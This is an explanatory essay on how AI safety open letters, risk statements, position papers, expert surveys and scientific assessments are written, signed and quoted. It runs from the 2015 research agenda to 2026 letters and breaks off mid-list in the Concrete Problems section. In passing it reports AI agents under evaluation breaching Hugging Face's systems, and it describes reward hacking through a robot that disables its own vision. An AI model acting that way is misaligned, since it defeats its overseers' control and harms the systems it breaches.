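# Consensus statements and scientific assessments in AI safety: how they are made, quoted and used

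## What counts as a consensus or synthesis document in AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, malfunction or the disruption of society as AI systems spread. Much of what outsiders know about expert opinion in the field comes from collective documents: open letters with many signatories, one-sentence warnings, papers with dozens of authors, surveys, and long reports commissioned by governments. People contribute to these documents in different ways, such as signing a letter, answering a questionnaire or reviewing a chapter. Only some of these involve agreeing with anyone else, so the documents should not all be treated as the same kind of evidence about what experts think.

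### Two terms

Most of these documents concern general-purpose AI, which the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; the International Report for short) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The category includes chatbots, video generators, agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and programs that predict the structure of many classes of molecule. It excludes systems built for one job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the self-driving car as an example of what it leaves out.

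"Loss of control" is harder to define. In the International Report, it covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN Panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly to assess AI, gave a broader definition in September 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the group's first thematic brief, uses the term for any case where people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down.

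The Panel's definition does not require the loss of control to last. An agent that defies its operators for an afternoon, until they shut it down, might meet that definition but would not meet the International Report's. In February 2026 the International Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. Seven months later, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International Report, said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system. New evidence explains some of the difference between these statements, and the change of definition may explain some too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists several other definitions, from failures of human oversight to AI that actively undermines control, and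 notes that writers on the subject often leave "control" undefined.

### Five kinds of document

An open letter is a public text that makes a claim or demand and collects signatures after it is written. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms building the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories agree on the request but not necessarily on the reasons for it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, commented that the letter helps to establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow to survive. Organisations also sign open letters, and the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include an actors'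 union, a teachers' union, a congress of Christian leaders and the campaign group Pause AI.

A short risk statement is an open letter cut down to a sentence or two. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It states that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagree about all three can sign it.

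A multi-author position paper presents an argument that its authors make together. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported on one such paper, in which more than 20 researchers warned that AI able to automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The authors included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity. A paper like this presents evidence, which a letter need not do. This one cited Anthropic's figures for AI's share of approved code at the company, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. However, the authors choose both the evidence and one another, and they don't have to include a sceptic.

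In an expert survey, the experts answer questions that somebody else has written. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers in the next round. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average estimate was at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years if existing practices continued. "Catastrophic" covered very different events, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". An average also doesn't show that the experts agreed, since a mean of 20% can come from a panel in which everyone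 answered 20% or from one split evenly between 5% and 35%.

The last kind is the scientific assessment, in which an appointed team gathers and weighs existing research to report what researchers know, without producing new results. This work is usually called evidence synthesis. The International Report and the UN Panel's reports are the main examples in AI. Their writers have the final say over the text, whereas in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, governments review the summary for policymakers line by line.

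For a reader, the most useful differences concern who could have changed the wording and what a name on the document commits its owner to:

| Kind of document | Who writes | Who may change the text | What evidence it requires | What a name commits a person to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Organisers, usually a small group | The organisers; most signatories take it or leave it | None | The claim or demand as worded, for whatever reasons the signatory has |
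| Short risk statement | Organisers | The organisers, before signing opens | None | One or two sentences, and nothing about odds, timing or remedies beyond them |
| Multi-author position paper | The authors | The authors while drafting; also peer reviewers and editors if a journal publishes it | Argument and citations of the authors' choosing | The paper's argument, usually in a personal capacity |
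| Expert survey | A research team writes the questions and the analysis | The research team; respondents control only their own answers | A documented sample, questionnaire and method of analysis | For respondents, their own answers, often anonymous; for authors, the account of the results |
| Scientific assessment | An appointed team, often under a chair | The writers, after comments from reviewers; in the IPCC, governments also approve the summary | Existing research, which the writers weigh | Having contributed; not necessarily agreement with every finding |

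Documents do not always fit into one category. Many of the experts who answered Saeri and colleagues' questions are also among the paper's authors. The same people often contribute to several documents. Bengio chairs the International Report, co-chairs the UN Panel, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-wrote the September 2026 position paper, so the four documents with his name on them are not independent opinions.

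### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes an open letter on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI.
- 2018: Twenty-six authors from several institutions publish *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early position paper.
- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
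- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- November 2023: Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commission the International Report.
- January 2025: The first full edition of the International Report follows an interim edition of May 2024.
- April 2025: More than 100 participants from 11 countries meet in Singapore to discuss the draft of the first Singapore Consensus.
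- August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes the UN Panel.
- February 2026: The second full edition of the International Report appears, with a narrower focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.
- July 2026: The UN Panel releases its first report, and employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- September 2026: The UN Panel issues its first thematic brief, on loss of control.

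### Evidence, synthesis and consensus

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) separates three activities that people often conflate. Generating evidence means producing new findings through academic research, company reports or journalism. Synthesising evidence means organising those findings so that policymakers can use them. Scientists can do both without settling what they jointly believe. Forming consensus means that experts deliberate until they can state a position they share. The paper defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. By that standard, a petition is not enough to establish consensus, and a poll can at most detect one that already exists.

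In his view, AI policy has many sources of evidence and a few young mechanisms for synthesis, but a "complete void" where the third job should be. He helped write the International Report and called it the best synthesis available. He wanted it to remain a synthesis, which could identify existing agreement and pass on the results of deliberation elsewhere. Producing it already took more than a hundred people many months, and he saw no sense in adding another task.

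The International Report's section on loss of control shows why the distinction matters. Bengio and colleagues accurately report that experts disagree. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think catastrophe implausible, because AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported the work. Yet FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on a minor website, is subtitled "The First Global Scientific Consensus on AI Risks" and credits contributions from 29 nations. Someone who reads the subtitle first could easily conclude that a hundred experts and 29 governments jointly expect AI to escape human control. In fact, the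 governments nominated people to comment on drafts. The mistake is easy to make. Even the Singapore Consensus describes the International Report as "backed by" 29 governments, which fairly describes their support for the project but sounds like approval of its contents.

As a remedy, Bommasani proposed giving the third job to NeurIPS, the leading annual conference in AI research. He argued that a consensus process needs legitimacy among scientists, which comes from expertise and open participation. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024. The process also needs credibility outside the field, which depends on evidence and on freedom from coercion. He thought the international AI summits were too political for this role. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the 2023 summit of addressing the full spectrum of AI risk. Her successor, J.D. Vance, told delegates in 2025 that he had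 not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani suggested starting small, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after the conference. He proposed covering technical questions on which policy already depends, such as which tests of AI models count as state of the art, or whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

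Bommasani expected two objections: that policy is none of NeurIPS's business, and that AI researchers disagree too deeply. He replied to the second that climate scientists had also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's sustained effort, and that people who differ on the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. That seems right for questions about measurement, but it is less reassuring for questions like the likelihood of loss of control, where much of the dispute is about systems that do not exist yet. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and believes that conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review can manage the problem. However, a company has much less at stake in the review of a paper than in a decision about which of its models a regulator should cover.

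The Singapore Consensus, which Bommasani leaves out of his list of alternatives, comes closest to a counterexample. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) describes a planning committee that wrote a consultation draft, sent it to every conference participant and revised it through several rounds of written and in-person comment, aiming to capture "points of broad consensus". The 2026 edition repeated the exercise with participants from 13 countries. This process is deliberative and produces a shared text, but the organisers restricted it to priorities for technical research and excluded research on AI policy, the area in which Bommasani saw the void. People can also agree that evaluations of dangerous capabilities need more work while disagreeing about what they will find. In their account of the process, the organisers don't specify how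 much agreement counts as "broad".

Bommasani wrote before the UN Panel was in place. He mentions it only in a footnote, where he calls its function unclear and suggests that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 may have put its role in jeopardy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Whether the Panel does the missing third job depends partly on how the terms are defined. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief, classes the Panel among "scientific consensus mechanisms" but describes the work of such mechanisms as synthesising evidence, which puts Bommasani's second and third jobs under one name. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, treats the report's definition of AI as the consensus of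 its 40 experts and objects that the wording obscures the people who design and develop these systems. Even if all 40 agree on the definition, that doesn't show that the field does. Bommasani had made a similar point about an earlier UN advisory body on AI, which by design could include far fewer scientists than a conference can.

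## How do open letters and short statements decide what to say?

Every claim in an open letter gives somebody a reason not to sign. Organisers who want many names therefore cut claims, or word them loosely enough for people with different views to accept. Suppose 90% of the people they approach agree with each claim, independently of their views on the others. Only about 35% would then agree with every claim in a ten-claim letter. In practice, many people sign texts they partly reject, which keeps the number of signatures up but makes it harder to know what any of the signatories meant.

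### Voting at Asilomar

In January 2017, two years after its letter on research priorities, the Future of Life Institute brought academics and industry leaders together at Asilomar, California, to find out whether the field had a shared vision for AI. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the resulting principles were drafted. Staff compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI, distilled it into draft principles and revised the draft after surveying the attendees. At the conference, small groups revised it again, sometimes producing competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled everyone on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

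Few open letters give prospective signatories so much say over the wording. However, the 90% threshold applied to each principle separately. If exactly 90% of attendees had backed each one and their objections had been unrelated, only about 9% would have backed all 23. It is even possible that nobody did, since if a different tenth of the attendees had opposed each of ten principles, everyone would have opposed one. Opinions about AI probably cluster, so the share who backed all 23 was likely much higher than 9%, but the Institute's account doesn't give it. The account also doesn't list the principles that missed the threshold, which would have shown where the attendees disagreed.

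Many of the principles that were kept contain a qualifier that limits what they require. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible". Catastrophic risks should be met with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so a person who expects no impact has not committed to any effort. An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", though the principle doesn't specify by whom.

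One principle is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed, agreed because he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, concluded that safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that.

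### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's next major letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), was far more specific. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

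According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories first learned of the letter when the Institute asked them to sign.

The letter was detailed, but its central demand was vague. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Institute answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which it didn't name. It also conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, which left open what should happen when the pause ended.

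### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote lists twelve works in support. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models can be too big. All four publicly objected to the letter within days.

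They did not reject everything in the letter. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they had themselves proposed in 2021. They thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these. They also objected to the organiser. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they called the Institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed. Their own position, as summarised in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was that the harms are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and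 exploitative labour practices. (DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded.)

Mitchell argued in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a narrative that benefits the Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was one of the Institute's supporters. His foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

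The Institute replied that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, that it had supported measures against them such as the EU's AI Act, and that the two sets of concerns were not mutually exclusive. The letter partly supports this, since the first two of its four opening questions are about propaganda and jobs. But a letter can have only one headline demand, and this letter's was about future systems. The Institute said in its FAQ that the pause would not affect products already on the market, the ones that worried Mitchell and her co-authors.

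The FAQ did not address the citation. Citing a paper doesn't commit its authors to the citing text's conclusions, and this paper does describe risks from language models. But the Institute had cited it in a sentence about human-competitive intelligence, which the paper's authors considered imaginary, and a reader who glanced at the footnote could easily have taken them for supporters.

### What the signatories wanted

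For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the people who did sign for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, requesting a half-hour interview and offering a questionnaire to anyone without the time. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. The paper was written for a university course and was not peer reviewed, and the interviewees approved how it represented them.

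Almost none of them had signed hoping to get a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

They mostly wanted attention, though from different people. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield expected little from the signatures themselves and hoped to reach regulators. Vardi valued the letter because in it many technology leaders said publicly for the first time that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

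Only a few signatories shared the fear expressed in the letter that humanity might lose control to nonhuman minds. One of them, James Koppel, a specialist in programming tools, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Many others were mainly worried about misinformation, phishing, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs or the concentration of power. Winfield complained that companies were releasing products they didn't understand, which he called "bad engineering". Several of these worries are close to those of Mitchell and her colleagues, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots". They had decided that the letter would do harm, but the signatories evidently thought it would help, even though they half disagreed with it.

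The interviews show that some prominent experts signed without believing in the main danger or wanting the main remedy. The Institute didn't dispute this, and wrote in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". We can't tell from the sample how common each view was, because only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, MIT was over-represented, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves.

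### Twenty-two words on extinction

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which left much less to disagree with. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that he had initiated the statement. He said that for most of his career the risk of human extinction from AI had been a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The statement's preamble gives its aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts share such concerns. Common knowledge here means that the experts are worried, know that the others are worried, and know that the others know this.

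Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had considered what a longer text would do. In remarks quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, he said that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The magazine added that the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The sentence accommodates them at almost every step:

- "Mitigating" means making the risk smaller. The statement doesn't specify by how much or at what cost, and a company can sign it and carry on building, as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did.
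- "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that there is some risk, but comes with no probability and no date. It also has no mechanism. The words would cover an AI system that escapes human control as well as a terrorist who uses a chatbot to engineer a virus.
- "should be a global priority" leaves room for any number of other priorities. No government, company or international body has been given the job, and there is no policy for it to carry out.
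- "alongside other societal-scale risks" has at least two readings. AI might simply belong on the same list as the other risks, or it might deserve as much attention as they get.
- "such as pandemics and nuclear war" conveys seriousness. It doesn't settle the policy, because governments handle the two examples very differently, one with vaccines and disease surveillance and the other with treaties and deterrence.

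Somebody who thinks the risk is zero, or too small to bother with, could not honestly sign the sentence, but signing it doesn't require a high estimate of the risk. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reason that, with eight billion people alive, this amounts to eight million deaths in expectation, as many as in a severe pandemic. Someone who puts it at 50% could sign the same sentence, and the list of names would not show which view was more common among the signatories.

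The Center for AI Safety's publicity was worded less carefully than its statement. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a claim about the size of the risk, but the signatories had agreed only to a claim about priorities. The release also describes the coalition as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, although signatures cannot establish that.

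More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Some signatories came from outside the industry, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who gave his reasons in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). He had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. This is a reason to take warnings seriously in general, and he could hold it without a firm view of how AI might kill everyone.

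Fortune also noted that Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the pause letter but not this one, and that nobody from Meta had signed. The Center pointed out Meta's absence in its own press release. Absences are hard to interpret, though, because someone who did not sign may have refused, ignored the request or never received one.

Some experts objected to the statement's brevity. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI wrote that he favoured reducing any risk, but that wording like this was bound to cause alarm and should be more specific. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and educator, was also sceptical. He wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he respected some of the people who believed in the risk. The statement contained no argument for him to assess, so he set out to ask them how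 AI could cause extinction. One of the Center's aims was to start such conversations, according to its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

### Red lines, to be drawn later

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, but leaves the content of those lines to be decided later. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Its launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), describes the red lines as "do-not-cross" limits.

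The call says the red lines must be "clear and verifiable", but doesn't specify any. In their FAQ, the organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation. They add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. People who would disagree about where to draw a line on autonomous weapons can therefore sign together.

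The organisers also widened the text's appeal by adding dangers that concern people in different fields, from labour economics to biosecurity. These include engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The campaign reports more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The names featured on its website include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not the chief executives who had signed the extinction statement.

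After the launch, the organisers began to fill in the blanks. They held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas came up "independently" every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The organisers see potential convergence in the workshops' results. There may be some, but one campaign convened all the workshops, and its own examples of red lines cover all six areas, so the results were probably less independent than "convergence" suggests. It is also much easier to agree that cyberattacks need a red line than to agree on which model has crossed it.

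### Consensus as a condition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". In a separate paragraph of context, the Institute defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It didn't specify who would impose the prohibition, or at what point work on ordinary AI becomes work on superintelligence.

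The first condition is unusual because most collective documents present agreement among experts as a reason to act, whereas here a lack of agreement keeps a ban in place. The statement gives no threshold for "broad", and no institution has the job of announcing that scientists have reached it. Bommasani complains that AI policy has no mechanism for forming consensus. Without one, the ban could continue by default even if most researchers had changed their minds. Scientists would also have to agree about the safety of a system that nobody had yet built. Supporters may regard this as a fair burden of proof for something so dangerous, while opponents could reasonably call the ban permanent in practice.

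The wording lets signatories choose between these readings. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the same text as a moratorium, which is usually temporary.

The coalition was very broad. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, as a supporter. The Future of Life Institute made it easier for admirers of AI to join by separating superintelligence from useful tools, which its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* suggested could bring about a "pro-human AI renaissance". The heads of the leading AI companies had been able to sign the extinction statement without changing course.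 Signing this one would have meant asking governments to prohibit superintelligence, which many of those companies say they aim to build.

### Letters of 2026

Two of the main letters of 2026 came from employees, who have more to lose by signing than most professors do. Early in the year, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that ruled out using its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to lift either limit. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. The request was narrow, naming two uses of AI and two companies that could act on it.

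*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from staff of frontier AI companies, shows how a smaller request can attract people closer to the technology. The 2023 letter demanded a pause, while *Pacing the Frontier* calls for developing the tools for pacing, which someone can support while undecided about whether to use them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March, instead sought a broad range of endorsers and united them behind the idea that AI should serve humanity.

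### Checking the names

Pranksters added false names to the pause letter after someone shared the embargoed text on social media. PC Gamer, citing Vice, reported that these included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Institute tightened its process and assured readers that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but this assurance did not cover the rest of the list.

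The Future of Life Institute now checks signatures on its open letters at two levels. Every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review, according to the letters' pages. The label "verified" means that the Institute has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration that they signed.

Shorter lists of signatories are easier to verify. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its extinction statement by email or personal contact. A commenter on the announcement of *Statement on AI Extinction*, who had also signed the pause letter, thought that focusing on public figures made it easier to verify signatories quickly. The red lines campaign accepts only individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", reviews each submission and sends a confirmation email.

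Large signature totals need more caution. One count for the superintelligence statement was 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) noted that Ekō's version seemed to involve less checking. The total later passed 134,000. For the pause letter, Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, but in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) reported more than 30,000 after a year, and the Institute's page shows 31,810. The larger figure may have included submissions that the Institute never accepted, but neither source explains the gap.

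Verifying a signature can confirm only that a person signed, but some organisers also collect signatories' reasons. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,440 people who endorsed a text on AI in research. It marks verified email addresses and lets signatories attach comments. One asked how anyone can trust AI results that human experts lack the time or methods to verify.

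## How do short expert papers set research priorities?

Experts can agree on a list of research problems more easily than on a demand for a pause, because the list doesn't require anyone to stop what they are doing, and people whose favourite problem is missing can often get it added. The harder disagreements come later, when somebody has to divide a budget between the items.

A paper's list of problems can influence research priorities in several ways. A funder may copy its headings into a call for proposals, so that applicants describe their work in those terms. Researchers may turn an item into a test or a simulated environment, which gives other people something to compete on. Surveys and courses may treat the headings as the natural way to divide the field, and problems that fit none of them then get less attention. But researchers may also continue their existing work and describe it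 in the new terms. Citation counts can't distinguish these cases, because a paper gets one citation whether it changed somebody's plans or was only needed for an introduction. Better evidence of influence would be a funding call, a syllabus or a set of tests that would have looked different without the list.

### The 2015 letter and its grants

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 was based on a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark is the Institute's president. Two of its volunteers contributed heavily to the first version, and attendees of its conference in Puerto Rico that month gave comments. The paper presents its items as unranked examples from a list that is not exhaustive.

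The short-term half includes questions from economics, law and ethics, such as which jobs AI will automate first, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. Its computer science questions fall under four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that a system that meets them doesn't still misbehave), security and control. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up can do best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again, which is a failure of validity. The long-term half applies the same four headings to AI that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks, so a researcher who thought such systems were centuries away could still support the short-term half.

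Elon Musk supplied the money. According to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, he committed $10 million and said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." This is the Institute's own account, but it is fairly direct evidence that the signatures mattered to at least one donor.

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), referred applicants to the agenda and repeated many of its topics. The Institute also set a priority that the agenda lacked. It favoured research that would help keep AI beneficial even if AI came to far exceed its current capabilities, and excluded projects that aimed only to make AI more capable.

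Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. The Future of Life Institute chose 37: 32 research projects, four conference and education grants, and a $1.5 million policy centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Institute's figures for the total awarded differ. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the grants listed in it add up to $6.7 million. The programme's web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

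Most of the grants fit a heading in the agenda. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 for faster verification of AI that controls physical systems, and Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons. Judging by the grant titles, nearly three-fifths of the money went to computer science, compared with the half or so that the Institute had expected, and 7% went to conferences and education, compared with an expected 15%. None of the titles mentions privacy, which had its own entry in the agenda.

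A good fit between a grant and the agenda doesn't show that the agenda changed anyone's plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, received $250,000 for a project called "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests". The applicants presented it as a response to the agenda, but the agenda cites an earlier research programme of the same name from the same organisation. So the agenda included work that was already under way, and the grant paid for more of it. The largest research grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell, the agenda's first author, and five of the people he and his co-authors thanked for feedback also won grants. The field was small and the proposals went through peer review, so some overlap is unsurprising.

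The terms of the grants also affected which research got done. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, added $1,186,000 to the programme and followed the selection closely. It reported that some applicants couldn't tell which research was eligible, and that finalists were advised to ask for less than $100,000. It suspected that the pressure to keep budgets low had deterred some strong applicants, and that their absence partly explained why deep learning, the technique behind today's most capable AI systems, was somewhat under-represented.

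Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. The Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but these totals don't show what the grantees would have done without the programme. The reviewers' rough guess was that nine promising projects probably wouldn't have happened without it. Another eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the reviewers thought these people would have been fairly likely to pursue similar projects anyway. Daniel Dewey, the main judge of the projects, had little confidence in these judgements. He had co-written the agenda and helped to run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy. The reviewers had also become more worried about proposals that are presented as safety research but continue work the researchers would have done anyway.

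The best evidence of influence beyond the grants comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF programme director had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and that Russell had argued for adding language similar to the Institute's call. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on AI systems that monitor themselves, recognise their limits and behave as intended after deployment. However, it offered no new money, and the proposals had to compete with others in an existing programme.

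### Five problems and a cleaning robot

One of the Institute's smaller grants, $50,000 for research on human oversight of AI, went to Paul Christiano at Berkeley. It helped to support his work on a paper that became better known than the agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to discuss AI accidents without invoking superintelligence, which they thought could lead to speculation that lacked precision. The six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, chose problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day. They illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

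- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask people about every object it finds, but it still has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
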